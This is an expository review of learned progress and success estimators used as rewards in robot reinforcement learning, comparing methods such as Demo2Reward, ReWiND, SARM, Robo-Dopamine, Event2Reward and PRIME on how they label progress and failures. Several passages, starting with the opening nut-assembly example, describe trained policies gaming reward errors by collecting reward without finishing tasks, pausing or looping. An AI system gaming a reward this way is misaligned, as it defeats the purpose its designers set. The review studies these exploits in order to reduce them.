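In a simulated nut-assembly task, Qwen3-VL was asked at every step whether the robot had finished, and its answer was used as the reward. The model often output "yes" too early, for instance when the robot had only picked up the nut. The policy exploited these errors, collecting more and more reward over five training runs without ever completing the task.

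Demo2Reward needs 3 to 10 demonstrations of the new task, with a label for each frame that says whether the robot has finished. It works as follows:

1. Cut each demonstration into clips that start at the beginning and end at successive frames.
2. Ask the judge, with the current instruction, whether each clip shows a completed task.
3. Show a second vision-language model some of the judge's mistakes and have it write a new instruction.
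4. Keep the new instruction if it scores better, and repeat for 100 rounds.

The score is the share of unfinished clips that the judge correctly rejects, plus 0.01 times the share of finished clips that it accepts. On a task of picking up a can and placing it elsewhere, the judge given the original instruction accepted every finished clip but also 26.1% of the unfinished ones, for a score of 0.749. With the best new instruction, it rejected every unfinished clip and accepted 68.8% of the finished ones, for a score of 1.007. An instruction that made the judge reject every clip would score almost as high, at 1.000, but would be useless as a reward. Gumbsch and colleagues found that a search that reached such an instruction rarely recovered, so they ran ten searches per task and kept the best result.

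These percentages come from the same demonstrations that guided the search, so training a policy is a more informative test. On four Meta-World tasks with ten runs each, Demo2Reward outperformed every other learned reward, including RoboReward. On a real robot putting a lid on a pot, Demo2Reward matched a hand-defined success check over three runs. After about 100 episodes, the robot's success rate was 20% higher than with the original instruction.

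The method corrects premature judgments of success. Its negative examples all come from successful demonstrations, at moments before the task is finished, so none shows a robot completing the action on the wrong object. The method is also less convenient than a general-purpose model, because each new task needs its own demonstrations and a search that takes hours.

### What the gains in success show

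On several real robots, policies improved without a person grading their attempts and without task-specific training of the reward model. This is strong evidence that the scores contain usable information. It is weaker evidence that one model will work wherever a robot needs a reward, as the results for RoboReward illustrate:

| Experiment | Starting policy | Success with RoboReward |
|---|---|---|
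| Lee and colleagues, real robot | Pretrained on many tasks | 5% to 50%; 10% to 80% |
| *Robometer*, real robot | Pretrained on many tasks | 20% to 55%; no gain on a two-stage task |
| Schroeder and colleagues, mostly simulation | Random | Near zero except on some Meta-World tasks |
| Gumbsch and colleagues, simulation | Trained on a few demonstrations | No meaningful success on four Meta-World tasks |

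The differences have several possible causes. RoboReward was trained on real-robot videos, so simulated images may be unfamiliar to it. A random policy produces behaviour unlike either a demonstration or a near miss. The experiments also used different algorithms, so their results can't distinguish between these explanations.

The successful online runs on real robots with RoboReward and Robometer were also fairly undemanding tests of whether a policy would exploit the reward. They lasted 6,000 to 10,000 steps, and DSRL restricted the policy to movements it could already produce. Longer training, or an algorithm that can change the policy more freely, might expose errors in the reward that these runs didn't. Gumbsch and colleagues also point out that studies on real robots, including RoboReward's, often report a single training run. Twenty trials measure how well one trained policy performs,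 but don't show whether another run would learn the same behaviour.

An exploit can also spread while the success rate rises, which can make it easy to miss. If Luo and colleagues had counted only successes in their drawer experiment, training on Robometer would have looked like a clear improvement.

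## The case for training on failed behaviour

Suppose every training video is a successful demonstration in which the arm reaches for a drawer handle, grips it and pulls the drawer open. The videos then contain no example of the arm reaching for the handle without making progress. An estimator trained on them can give a high score to an arm that makes the same motions but misses the handle, or that opens the drawer but knocks over a glass. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that this gap in the data explains why estimators over-reward bad behaviour. They want robotics researchers to collect and publish examples of failed, clumsy and even hazardous behaviour on the same scale as demonstrations.

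Failures are scarce in robot datasets. Language-model developers can generate bad text easily, but a bad robot rollout takes time and may damage the robot. Most policies also learn by imitation, which needs good examples, so the people who assemble the datasets usually filter failures out.

### Comparing estimators with human judges

Tian and colleagues tested three estimators on rollouts from RoboArena, the source of RoboReward's natural failures. In RoboArena, a human evaluator chooses an instruction, and several policies attempt it on the same robot from similar starting positions. The evaluator scores each rollout from 0 to 100 without knowing which policy produced it. The test covered 723 tasks, with two to six rollouts each.

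The estimators were ReWiND, which the researchers trained on Open X-Embodiment demonstrations; GVL, which ran on GPT-5; and Robo-Dopamine, which also receives a picture of the goal. According to Tian and colleagues, all three use substitutes for real robot failures, such as artificial negatives or general knowledge from pretraining.

The researchers added up each estimator's scores over all the frames of a rollout. They then took every pair of rollouts of the same task to which the evaluator had given different scores, and checked whether the estimator's totals put them in the same order. If $P_c$ is the set of such pairs for task c, and $D_c$ is the fraction that the estimator puts in the wrong order, the accuracy is

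$$A = 1-\frac{\sum_c |P_c|\,D_c}{\sum_c |P_c|}$$

Suppose the evaluator gives three rollouts 0, 40 and 100, and the estimator's totals are 30, 25 and 60. The estimator ranks the first two rollouts in the wrong order and the other two pairs correctly, so $D_c$ is 1/3. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

The three estimators had accuracies of 0.72 to 0.77 on picking up and placing objects. Accuracy fell to the low or middle 0.6s on pouring and on turning objects to a new position, and it was 0.52 to 0.62 on tool use, such as erasing a whiteboard.

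Tool use accounts for only 47 of the 723 tasks. With two rollouts per task, the standard error would be about 7 percentage points, so the differences between the estimators on these tasks may be noise. The gap between task types is more convincing, because even the worst estimator on pick-and-place did better than the best one on tool use.

It is less clear that a lack of failures in the training data causes the gap. Tool use may also be rarer in demonstrations and harder to judge from video, and two people might not always agree on it. The comparison included no model trained on many real failures, such as Robometer, so it didn't test whether such training helps.

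The accuracy figures also don't measure over-rewarding directly, because underrating a good rollout counts as the same error as overrating a bad one. The totals are sums over frames, so they can favour longer rollouts, as the level reward does, and more failure data wouldn't necessarily fix that.

### The lid and the nuts

Two videos show the over-rewarding. Tian and colleagues recorded one on their own robot, with the instruction to lift a lid with two hands and put it carefully on the table without hitting the bowl. The robot lifted the lid and moved it towards the table, but knocked it into the bowl. The scores from all three estimators rose, even during the collision.

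In the other, a RoboArena rollout, the robot had to pour nuts from a red cup onto a plate. It tipped the cup and spilled nuts outside the plate while the scores from ReWiND and GVL kept rising.

In both cases, most of the motion was right, but the robot failed to meet a condition that was either stated in the instruction (don't hit the bowl) or implied by it (the nuts should land on the plate). Value-order correlation would be high for the lid video.

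If an estimator gives a careless pour the same scores as a careful one, a policy gains nothing by being careful. If each step also carries a penalty, the policy gains by being careless when that is faster. This incentive is inferred from the reward formula, because Tian and colleagues didn't train a policy on these scores.

### Adding failures to the prompt

The second half of the paper tests whether exposure to failures helps. The researchers used only GVL, because it can take examples in its prompt without retraining. They tried three prompts, each of which added something to the one before:

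1. Descriptions of failures. A language model condensed the evaluators' written comments on a task into a short list of common failures, such as grasping the right object but not releasing it.
2. Images from real rollouts in which those failures occurred.
3. A reward label for each frame of a failed rollout. RoboArena has no such labels, so the researchers had GVL score a pair of rollouts ten times. They kept a set of scores whose totals agreed with the human preference, and used the scores for the worse rollout as the example.

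Descriptions alone made little or no difference. Adding the images improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks such as pick-and-place and pushing, where failures tend to be easy to see. On harder tasks such as pouring and tool use, the images weren't enough, but adding the reward labels improved accuracy by about 10%. In one rollout, the robot dropped a whiteboard wiper partway through, and GVL's score fell sharply only when the prompt included the labels.

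This supports the view that estimators should be trained on failures, and suggests that a written list of failures is a poor substitute. But the descriptions came from comments on the same tasks that GVL judged, so the test doesn't show that failures on one task help with another. The reward labels also carried extra information, because human preferences determined which ones were kept. Some of the improvement on the hardest tasks may therefore come from human judgment about how much to penalise a mistake, rather than from training on examples of it.

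### Playing successes backwards

Real failures are scarce, so several groups make artificial ones. ReWiND makes them by playing part of each successful video in reverse, which Zhang and colleagues call *video rewind*. The training program picks a random frame i, plays the video up to that frame, then plays k frames backwards. The progress label rises to i/T and then falls to (i − k)/T, where T is the length of the original video in frames. In a 200-frame video of a drawer opening, with i = 120 and k = 40, the label rises to 0.6 and falls to 0.4 as the drawer slides back.

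Without rewinding, a network could fit the labels by raising its score steadily whenever the video matches the instruction. Rewinding teaches it to distinguish movement towards the goal from movement away from it.

To test this, the team trained policies from scratch on 17 simulated tasks that the estimator hadn't seen. For each task, they saved two failures, two near-successes and two successes from different stages of training. The rank correlation between ReWiND's ordering of these three groups and the correct one was 0.82. Without rewinding, it fell to 0.56, and the average difference in reward between neighbouring groups fell from 0.41 to 0.27. The artificial examples therefore helped the estimator with failures that policies produced while they were still learning.

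Removing other parts of ReWiND's training data had similar effects, however. ReWiND also trains on several wordings of each instruction, and without these the correlation fell to 0.62 and the difference to 0.30. Without the demonstrations from the test environment, they fell to 0.18 and 0.08. Part of the benefit of rewinding may therefore come from adding variety to a small dataset. Familiarity with the scene mattered more than rewinding or varied wording.

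The main objection to rewinding is that real failures happen forwards in time, as Liang and colleagues point out. Zhang and colleagues say that if a video of a robot picking up a cup reverses just after the grasp, the robot appears to drop the cup. But in the reversed video, the gripper lowers the cup, then opens and backs away. When a robot really drops a cup, the cup falls by itself and may tip over or roll, while the arm often continues towards the goal.

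How well rewound videos represent failure depends on the task. A drawer opening in reverse looks much like a drawer closing, so rewinding represents that failure well. A rewound video of pouring shows nuts flying up into the cup, but it never shows nuts beside the plate, because none landed there in the original. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some rewound videos are physically impossible, but argue that these should do no harm because a policy will never produce them. That may be right, but the estimator still has no examples of the failures that a policy can produce.

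On a real two-armed robot, an hour of reinforcement learning with ReWiND's reward raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%. A person also watched each attempt, and when the robot succeeded, gave it a bonus and ended the attempt. This limited what the policy could gain from the estimator's errors. Zhang and colleagues found that training didn't help a policy that confidently performed the wrong task. They attribute this partly to a constraint that kept the policy close to its earlier behaviour, and partly to how long it takes to unlearn bad behaviour.

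### Simulating failures

A simulator can produce failures that do run forwards. Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DenseReward*, wrote a program that has a simulated arm reach for an object, grasp it, lift it, move it and place it. The program then disturbs one of these phases to cause a particular failure. It also assigns the score that the estimator should learn for each frame:

| Outcome | How the program produces it | Target score | Episodes |
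|---|---|---|---|
| Success | No disturbance | Rises throughout | 2,303 |
| Collision | Turns off collision avoidance | Rises until the collision, then declines | 2,511 |
| Miss | Shifts the grasp so the gripper closes on air | Rises until the failed grasp, then declines | 2,603 |
| Fall | Adds random rotations while carrying the object | Rises until the drop, then declines | 2,295 |
| Jitter | Adds small random errors to the joints | Lower than for a smooth motion | 2,514 |
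| Recovery | Causes a collision, then plans a clear path | Drops, then rises again | 255 |

A disturbance doesn't always have the intended effect. A shifted gripper may still catch the object, for example, so the program checks the object's position and discards episodes that don't match their label.

An estimator can learn distinctions from these examples that it can't learn from rewinding. In a miss, the arm approaches correctly and closes its gripper, and the only sign of failure is that the object doesn't move. From the jitter episodes, the estimator learns to score clumsy motion lower than smooth motion. People penalised something similar in the RoboArena rollouts. Recoveries, in which a robot corrects its own mistake, make up only 2% of the simulated episodes.

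Fang and colleagues added episodes from two other simulators and from DROID, a collection of real-robot recordings, for a total of 26,579. When they left out all the failures, the average error of the predicted score rose from 0.081 to 0.131 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the test episodes came from the same sources as the training episodes, so the comparison shows that the model learned these types of failure, but not whether it would recognise others.

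Learning from simulation appears to transfer poorly to real video. The average error was 0.081 or lower on each of the three simulators but 0.259 on DROID, even though the dataset included 1,486 real failures from DROID. The other models compared did worse on DROID, with errors of 0.48 or more, but they hadn't been trained on Fang and colleagues' labels.

Liang and colleagues warn that an estimator can learn to detect signs of the disturbance instead of the failure itself. In these data, random rotations of the arm precede every simulated fall, so an estimator could learn to lower its score when the arm twists and then miss a real cup that slips from a steady gripper. This might explain the errors on DROID, but Fang and colleagues' results don't test it.

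The model seemed useful as an additional reward. On a real robot, adding it to a completion signal raised success at stacking cups from 6 to 8 out of 10 trials, and at putting a ball in a basket from 4 to 7. These samples are small. The policy also had little opportunity to find exploits, because the reward still included the completion signal and training took only about 20 rollouts on the first task and 10 on the second.

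### Learning different ways to fail

In *Adapt2Reward*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied how a model should learn from a collection of failures. Their model turns a video and an instruction into lists of numbers and uses the similarity between the lists as the reward. It learned mostly from videos of people, which rarely show failures. A model trained this way can tell opening a drawer from closing one, but may not notice that a drawer has been left partly open.

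The simplest remedy is to train the model to give high scores to successful robot videos and low scores to failed ones. Yang and colleagues warn that with little robot data, the model may learn to score the particular successes in its training set high and everything else low.

Their alternative is to sort failures by type. After each pass through the data, an algorithm divides the failed videos of each task into three groups by visual similarity. Each group gets a *failure prompt*, which is a list of numbers that the model learns and attaches to the instruction. No person writes these prompts or names the failures they stand for. Let v represent a failed video, t the plain instruction, and $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ the instruction with each of the three prompts attached. If the video belongs to group k, training increases

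$$\frac{\exp(v\cdot f_k/\tau)}{\exp(v\cdot t/\tau)+\exp(v\cdot f_1/\tau)+\exp(v\cdot f_2/\tau)+\exp(v\cdot f_3/\tau)}$$

where τ is a constant that controls how sharply the model separates the options. Because the similarity to the plain instruction appears only in the denominator, training pushes it down, and with it the reward for the failed video. A second term pushes successful videos away from all three failure prompts. The model therefore learns to separate success from several recurring ways of failing at the same task.

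In simulated tests, a planner used the reward to choose between movements. Adding failures to the training data raised the success rate substantially, and failure prompts worked better than success-or-failure labels. On an unfamiliar task, the model trained with these labels gave high rewards to failed attempts. Including failures in the data therefore isn't always enough, because how a model learns from them affects whether it recognises new ones.

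Yang and colleagues collected some failures from random movements and others from attempts that nearly succeeded. A mixture of the two worked better than either alone, possibly because it covered a wider range of failures.

### Collecting failures from the policy itself

Designers choose manufactured failures in advance, but a policy may find failures that nobody thought to produce. Training a reward model on one kind of failure may also not help it detect another. Liang and colleagues tested VLAC-Cut, a reward model trained on failures, setbacks and recoveries. Among the specialised models given a single camera view, it was the best at detecting lost progress. Yet when the robot performed the motions of a task without any effect, or used the wrong object or destination, VLAC-Cut scored at least half of the failed attempts as high as a typical success.

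A natural response is to collect failures from the policy that the estimator will judge. In the drawer experiment, one round of rollouts from the untrained policy would have contained about 18 wrong-object failures, and a person watching could have labelled them before training made the problem worse.

During reinforcement learning, the policy produces rollouts anyway, so the added work is mainly having people grade them. If people grade every rollout, their verdicts can serve as the reward and the estimator isn't needed. If they grade only a sample, rarer failures are harder to catch. Grading one in twenty would cover 252 of the 5,040 rollouts in one of the drawer training runs. A failure that occurs in 0.5% of rollouts would appear about once in that sample, with a 28% chance of not appearing at all. The mix of failures also changes as the policy learns, so a collection made before training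 can become outdated.

Collecting failures before training takes more work, because the robot has to perform every attempt. Tian and colleagues list the work involved in RoboArena's evaluations: returning the scene to a similar starting position, making sure an untested policy is safe to run, and resetting everything afterwards. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, find the same trade-off across the field. Human verdicts best reflect what a task is meant to achieve, but they are infrequent and take a lot of effort to collect. Learned judges take little effort to consult but are less reliable on unfamiliar behaviour.

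Having the estimator output its uncertainty may not remove the need to collect failures. Tian and colleagues argue that with only successful examples, it is extremely hard to calibrate how often an estimator gives high scores to failures. To reduce the cost of collecting failures, they suggest that laboratories and companies keep those that already occur during debugging and routine use. Dangerous or unwanted behaviours that still look like progress are the ones a policy could exploit, and Tian and colleagues consider them the most informative.

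A sample of real failures can still be too narrow. RoboReward made larger errors when trained without synthetic failures, which Lee and colleagues attribute partly to RoboArena's use of a single type of robot. Tian and colleagues also see synthetic failures as a complement to real ones. They propose a cycle in which failures from deployed robots are used to improve simulators, which then generate more varied failures for training.

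*FailureGen* (2026) combines the two approaches to multiply recorded failures. Its video-generating model takes the robot's motion from a recorded failure and transfers it to a scene from a successful attempt. In a preliminary test, a failure detector trained only on real data found 28 of 36 periods of failure, while one also trained on generated videos found 33. Average precision, which also reflects false alarms, rose from 0.41 to 0.51. The test didn't involve training a policy, and the method can only vary failures that someone has already recorded.

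## The case against measuring progress by elapsed time

Adding failures to the training data leaves the labels on successful videos unchanged, and most of those labels still come from the frame count. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not All Actions Contribute Equally* that frame-count labels are flawed because they treat every action in a successful demonstration as equally useful. People steering a robot drift sideways, overshoot, pause and try again, even in demonstrations considered good.

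Discarding the clumsiest demonstrations solves only part of the problem. On a peg-insertion task, discarding them raised the success rate of a policy trained by imitation from 50% to 66.7%. When Wang and colleagues instead selected individual steps by how much they advanced the task, the success rate reached 100%.

### What a pause earns

In a 100-frame demonstration, an arm reaches for a drawer handle until frame 40, hovers in front of it until frame 60, then grips the handle and pulls. The label t/T gives frame 40 a value of 0.40 and frame 60 a value of 0.60, so hovering counts as 20% of the task. If only the 80 frames that moved the task forward counted, and counted equally, the label would reach 0.5 at frame 40, stay there during the pause and then rise to 1. The time label is therefore 0.1 too low when the pause begins and 0.1 too high when it ends.

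The damage depends on whether the estimator receives single images or the video so far. Frames 40 to 60 look almost alike, so an estimator that receives one image at a time can do little better than give them all their average label, about 0.5. An estimator that receives the video so far can use the length of the pause to fit the labels, raising its score as the arm hovers. A policy trained on changes in that score would receive a reward of 0.01 for each frame of hovering, the same as for a frame of pulling. This exploit is inferred from the labels, and nobody knows how long the score would keep rising if the policy paused for longer than any demonstration did.

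A slip causes a worse error. If the arm loses the handle at frame 45 and the drawer slides shut, the labels still rise. *Event2Reward* points out that the reward then credits the action that lost progress.

Time labels also conflict with one another. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of folding a T-shirt, where flattening takes much longer in some demonstrations than in others, so the same fully flattened shirt can get a label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

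Much of the evidence on better labels comes from *weighted imitation*, in which an estimator scores a fixed set of demonstrations and the policy learns most from the short bursts of motion where the score rises most. Because the estimator never scores new behaviour, these experiments can't show whether a policy would exploit it. They do test whether the scores separate useful motion from mistakes. Pure time labels can't separate the two within a demonstration of T frames, because every burst of H frames gains exactly H/T.

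Wang and colleagues tested weighted imitation on four real-robot tasks, using both noisy and expert demonstrations, with 30 trials per policy. An estimator trained on time labels led to lower success than plain imitation in all eight comparisons. However, two other time-based estimators, RECAP and ViVa, led to higher success than plain imitation on all four noisy datasets.

### When the robot has to back away

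An alternative is to measure the distance to the goal. A pause then earns nothing, but a necessary retreat is penalized. Suppose a cup stands 10 cm from its target, with a wall 15 cm high in between. Lifting the cup straight up to the top of the wall increases its distance from the target to about 18 cm, so the robot loses reward for a movement it has to make to succeed, yet it earns reward for pushing the cup against the wall.

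A policy that learns to stay at the wall would earn more reward by finishing, so it hasn't found an exploit. The fault lies in training, because the policy has to go through a period of lower reward before it can discover the larger gain, and many policies never get that far.

Wang and colleagues replaced their own measure, which follows recorded routes to the goal, with straight-line distance to test the difference. The success rate fell from 96.7% to 33.3% on a task that required opening a drawer and then placing an object, and from 70.0% to 56.7% on a difficult peg insertion. They explain that straight-line distance can't distinguish states that are equally far from the goal but belong to different stages of the task.

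### Falling scores and noisy scores

Researchers call a score *non-monotonic* if it doesn't rise throughout a video. A non-monotonic score is correct if it falls from 0.6 to 0.3 when a drawer slides back, but wrong if it flickers between 0.6 and 0.5 while the drawer keeps opening.

If the score does not fall when progress is lost, the policy keeps its reward for work it has undone. It then has no incentive to avoid dropping things, and it can earn more by repeating the work if the score rises again. If the score fluctuates while the task advances, the reward penalises some good actions and favours some bad ones, which mainly slows learning. The policy can exploit these fluctuations if it can control them or if the reward counts only increases in the score.

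Smoothing the score reduces flicker, but it can also hide real losses of progress. Wang and colleagues measured how smoothly eight estimators scored 30 expert demonstrations. They also selected 120 pairs of moments that differed in small but important ways, such as a peg just above its hole and a peg that had drifted sideways. ViVa was the smoothest estimator, but it put only 40.8% of the pairs in the right order, which is worse than guessing. Wang and colleagues' own estimator was almost as smooth and ordered 92.5% correctly. A smooth curve on a good demonstration is therefore weak evidence that the score will fall after a mistake.

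*Beyond Monotonic Progress* reports a similar gap for Robometer on four real tasks. Robometer's value-order correlation on clean successes was 0.994, but it scored the moments before a mistake higher than the moments around the retry in only 8.6% of comparisons.

### Stages, with elapsed time inside them

SARM keeps the time label but limits how far it can drift. Chen and colleagues assign the labels as follows:

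1. Divide the task into stages, and have people mark where each stage starts and ends in every video.
2. Calculate the average share of a video that each stage takes up. This becomes the stage's fixed share of the progress scale.
3. Give the start and end of each stage the same values in every video, and fill in the frames between them by elapsed time.

If stage k runs from frame $s_k$ to frame $e_k$, has an average share of $\bar\alpha_k$, and follows stages whose shares add up to $P_{k-1}$, the label is

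$$y_t=P_{k-1}+\bar\alpha_k\,\frac{t-s_k}{e_k-s_k}$$

Suppose picking up the shirt takes 10% of an average video and flattening it takes 50%. Progress then rises from 0.1 to 0.6 during flattening in every video, whether that stage takes twenty seconds or two minutes, so a flattened shirt always gets 0.6. But if the robot hesitates for half of the flattening stage, progress still rises by 0.25 during the hesitation.

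SARM uses one network to recognise the stage and another to estimate progress within it. For T-shirt folding, Chen and colleagues annotated 700 demonstrations and held out a tenth of them for testing. The estimator correctly classified 35 of 36 real rollouts as successes, partial successes or failures, compared with 27 for a ReWiND model trained on the same demonstrations with time labels. On a shorter task, unloading dishes from a rack, the gap was smaller, with 30 correct for SARM and 28 for ReWiND.

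They also used the scores for weighted imitation on 200 hours of folding demonstrations, with 12 trials per result:

| Training method | Fold a flattened shirt | Flatten and fold a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation, all demonstrations | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Plain imitation, only those under two minutes | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Weighted by ReWiND | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Weighted by SARM | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

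Chen and colleagues report that SARM also improved a policy trained by reinforcement learning on a simulated pick-and-place task. But the large gains on shirts come from imitation learning.

Dividing a task into stages helps less when mistakes happen within a stage. A peg that drifts a few millimetres off course, for example, stays in the same stage, where elapsed time still sets the label. On Wang and colleagues' difficult peg-insertion task, weighting by SARM gave 23.3% success from noisy demonstrations, compared with 20.0% for plain imitation. With expert demonstrations, it gave 46.7%, worse than the 66.7% for plain imitation.

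### Changes relative to what remains

Tan and colleagues also begin with stages in Robo-Dopamine. People mark the keyframes that separate them, and each stage gets an equal share of the progress scale. But the model doesn't learn to place a single moment on that scale. It receives a "before" and an "after" moment, along with the start and the goal, and predicts a signed change called a *hop*. If progress goes from x to y, the hop is

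$$h=\begin{cases}\dfrac{y-x}{1-x} & \text{if } y\ge x\\[2ex]\dfrac{y-x}{x} & \text{if } y<x\end{cases}$$

A hop measures an advance as a fraction of the progress remaining, and a setback as a fraction of the progress already made. A fall from 0.5 to 0.25 has a hop of −0.25/0.5 = −0.5, but the return from 0.25 to 0.5 has a hop of 0.25/0.75, or about +0.33.

A program computes the score by applying the hops one after another. The setback lowers the score to 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the recovery raises it to 0.25 + 0.33 × 0.75 ≈ 0.5. The score stays between 0 and 1 however many hops the program applies, whereas adding up ordinary differences could push it outside that range.

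The loop yields no net reward only if the two predictions are consistent. If the model predicts −0.4 for the setback and +0.4 for the recovery, the score goes from 0.5 to 0.3 and then to 0.58. Repeating the loop raises it further, towards a limit of 0.625. If the model misses the setback entirely but still predicts +0.33 for the recovery, six loops raise the score from 0.5 to 0.956, which is above the 0.95 threshold at which Tan and colleagues give the completion reward.

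Their method reduces this danger by averaging the running score with two other estimates, one measured from the start and one from the goal, neither of which accumulates errors. If both are accurate, missing the setback raises the averaged score to no more than 0.52, however often the robot loops.

Average success on three real tasks was 85.0% with all three estimates, 70.0% with the running score alone, and 65.7% and 62.5% with each of the other two alone. Tan and colleagues attribute the running score's lower success to errors that build up over long tasks. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues also associate this weakness with chains of comparisons. These figures don't show whether any policy learned to loop.

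Across eight real tasks, the full method reached 95.2% success, compared with 68.0% for reinforcement learning that rewarded only completion. The two used different training methods, so the reward may not explain the whole difference. On ten simulated tasks, final success was almost the same (81.0% and 79.9%), although training with the dense reward took fewer rollouts to get most of the way there. In 20 trials on each of three real tasks, the policies succeeded 19, 20 and 19 times, compared with 7, 5 and 8 for plain imitation.

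### Comparing moments around a mistake

When a cup slips from the gripper and falls back onto the table, progress is clearly lower than before the drop, even if it is hard to say whether it is now 0.2 or 0.4. *Event2Reward* trains an estimator on before-and-after comparisons like this one.

Annotators mark four types of event in real rollouts: progress stalls, progress is lost and then recovered, a failed attempt gets no further, or a failed attempt loses progress for good. They judge the state of the task instead of the movement, so a missed grasp counts as lost progress only if the robot had already been holding the object.

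Clean successes keep their time labels, which set the scale. The frames compared around an event get no numerical target. Suppose the estimator gives $p_a$ before the cup falls, $p_t$ while it lies on the table and $p_r$ after the robot has recovered it. The loss for the middle frame is

$$\left[\max\left(0,\;p_t-\min(p_a,p_r)+m\right)\right]^2$$

where m is a margin that the training program sets. With $p_a=0.60$, $p_r=0.55$, $p_t=0.58$ and m = 0.1, the loss is 0.13², or about 0.017. It disappears once $p_t$ falls to 0.45.

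An experiment on four simulated tasks, with five random seeds each, separates the effect of the comparisons from that of the extra data. Success averaged over training was 19.6% with an estimator that learned from time labels alone and 36.7% with one that also learned the comparisons. It was 19.4% when the same extra rollouts were used for preferences between whole videos, as in Robometer, and 19.1% when the comparison loss was switched off but the data mixture was unchanged. This is good evidence that the improvement came from the comparisons rather than the extra data, at least on those tasks.

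When the continued training used comparisons without time labels, the scores varied by only about 0.002 within a video, too little to guide a policy. Even the estimator trained on both often failed to lower its score when it should have. In 46 held-out rollouts that lost progress and never regained it, this estimator satisfied the annotated comparisons 54.5% of the time, up from 41.6% with time labels alone.

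A larger test covered 40 tasks in LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks. Averaged over its four groups of tasks, success was 62.5% with Event2Reward, 48.0% with Robometer, 47.5% with Robo-Dopamine and 44.4% with the completion reward alone. On real robots, each policy trained for 30 minutes, with three runs per task and 20 test episodes per run. Success on three insertion tasks averaged 60.0% with Event2Reward, 37.8% with Robometer and 23.3% with the completion reward alone. On three easier manipulation tasks, the figures were 90.0%, 81.7% and 66.7%, in the same order. Every policy received the completion reward, so none had to rely on a progress score to signal success.

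*Beyond Monotonic Progress* presents ReTVL, a method that needs only one mark per retry, placed when the person steering the robot starts to correct a mistake. Training pushes the score at that moment below the scores shortly before and after it, and leaves time labels off the surrounding frames. With 30 annotated recordings per task, the estimator scored the moments before a mistake above those around the retry in 74.0% of comparisons, compared with 8.6% for Robometer. The paper reports that simply lowering the numerical targets near retries worked poorly. In weighted imitation on four real tasks, with 20 trials each, ReTVL averaged 80% success, compared with 63% for a time-based estimator and 41% for plain imitation.

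*World Value Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) edits the videos instead of marking mistakes in them. According to *Event2Reward*, it keeps, repeats or reverses frames to produce labels that rise, stay level or fall. For instance, repeating frame 40 for twenty frames with the same label would teach the estimator that standing still is not progress. But the edits have the same limits as ReWiND's rewound videos, and real hesitation rarely looks like a repeated frame.

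### The shortest recorded route

Wang and colleagues' method, PRIME, derives its labels by comparing many demonstrations of the same task. It works as follows:

1. Treat each frame of each demonstration as a point, with the gripper's position and the camera images attached.
2. Link successive frames. Also link frames from different demonstrations if the gripper positions are close and the images look alike.
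3. Give each link a length based on how far the gripper moves, plus a smaller term for opening or closing it.
4. Find the shortest route along these links from each point to a successful end state. Its length is the remaining distance.
5. Train a network to predict that distance, and reward the policy when it shrinks.

A pause adds no distance, so the robot gets no reward for it. If a peg 2 cm above its hole drifts 3 cm to the side, the remaining distance can rise to 5 cm, then fall as the peg returns. The measure also works for the cup behind the wall, where the recorded route goes 15 cm up, 10 cm across and 15 cm down. Lifting the cup those first 15 cm shortens the remaining distance from 40 cm to 25 cm.

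Links between demonstrations allow the method to detect detours. If one person wandered from a position before reaching the goal, and another went almost straight to the goal from the same position, the first person's frame at that position gets the shorter distance. Wang and colleagues checked these links by moving the real arm between the linked positions, and more than 99.4% were physically possible.

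With noisy demonstrations, the success rates over 30 trials were:

| Task | Plain imitation | Time labels | SARM | Robometer | PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer and object | 86.7% | 80.0% | 90.0% | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| Peg | 33.3% | 16.7% | 53.3% | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| Difficult peg | 20.0% | 10.0% | 23.3% | 36.7% | 70.0% |
| Charger | 10.0% | 0.0% | 26.7% | 30.0% | 50.0% |

The advantage over the other estimators is clearest on precise tasks, where a small sideways error matters. These results again come from imitation. In a simulated test of reinforcement learning with three seeds, success was 54.0% with a reward for completion alone, 60.8% with a time-based reward and 67.4% with PRIME. The gap between the last two is slightly larger than the spread between seeds. The time-based reward helped even though Wang and colleagues had deliberately added errors to the demonstrations it was based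 on.

Measuring progress by movement also has drawbacks. A robot that must hold a jug still while water flows out earns no reward while it waits. False links between frames can also make a bad state appear closer to the goal than it is, by adding shortcuts the robot can't take. On the difficult peg task, the success rate ranged from 30.0% to 70.0% depending on how close two frames had to be before the program linked them.

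### What the new labels cost

None of these methods abandons the order of frames completely, and most still use elapsed time somewhere:

| Method | What people mark | What elapsed time still decides |
|---|---|---|
| SARM | Start and end of each stage | Progress within stages, and each stage's share |
| Robo-Dopamine | Keyframes between stages | Progress within stages |
| *Event2Reward* | Stalls, losses and recoveries | Labels on clean successes |
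| ReTVL | Start of each correction | Labels away from retries |
| PRIME | Which demonstrations succeeded | Nothing beyond which frames are neighbours |

Marking stages takes work for each new task, which *SARM2* (2026) tries to avoid by replacing task-specific stages with 22 general categories of action. In *HELP* (2026), Zhai, Zhang and colleagues collected 375,172 progress labels on about 28,000 videos to train VLAC-Cut. Their scale includes negative values, so it can show when a robot has left the scene worse than it found it. They use the model to remove idle and harmful segments from rollouts before imitation learning, not as a reward.

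Events can be hard to classify. For *Event2Reward*, a language model and a person independently annotated 8,146 RoboArena rollouts, and their main categories differed for about one in eight. Adapting the estimator to a new task was much easier and took about a minute of annotation for five flawed rollouts. The large event dataset may not be essential. On ten simulated tasks, leaving it out lowered the success rate from 72.2% to 70.1%, a smaller change than the variation between seeds.

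An estimator that misplaces a stage boundary can also create unearned reward. In the shirt example, a half-flattened shirt should score 0.35. If the estimator mistakes it for a flattened one, the score jumps to 0.6, and a policy rewarded for changes in the score gains an extra 0.25 by producing shirts that look flat enough.

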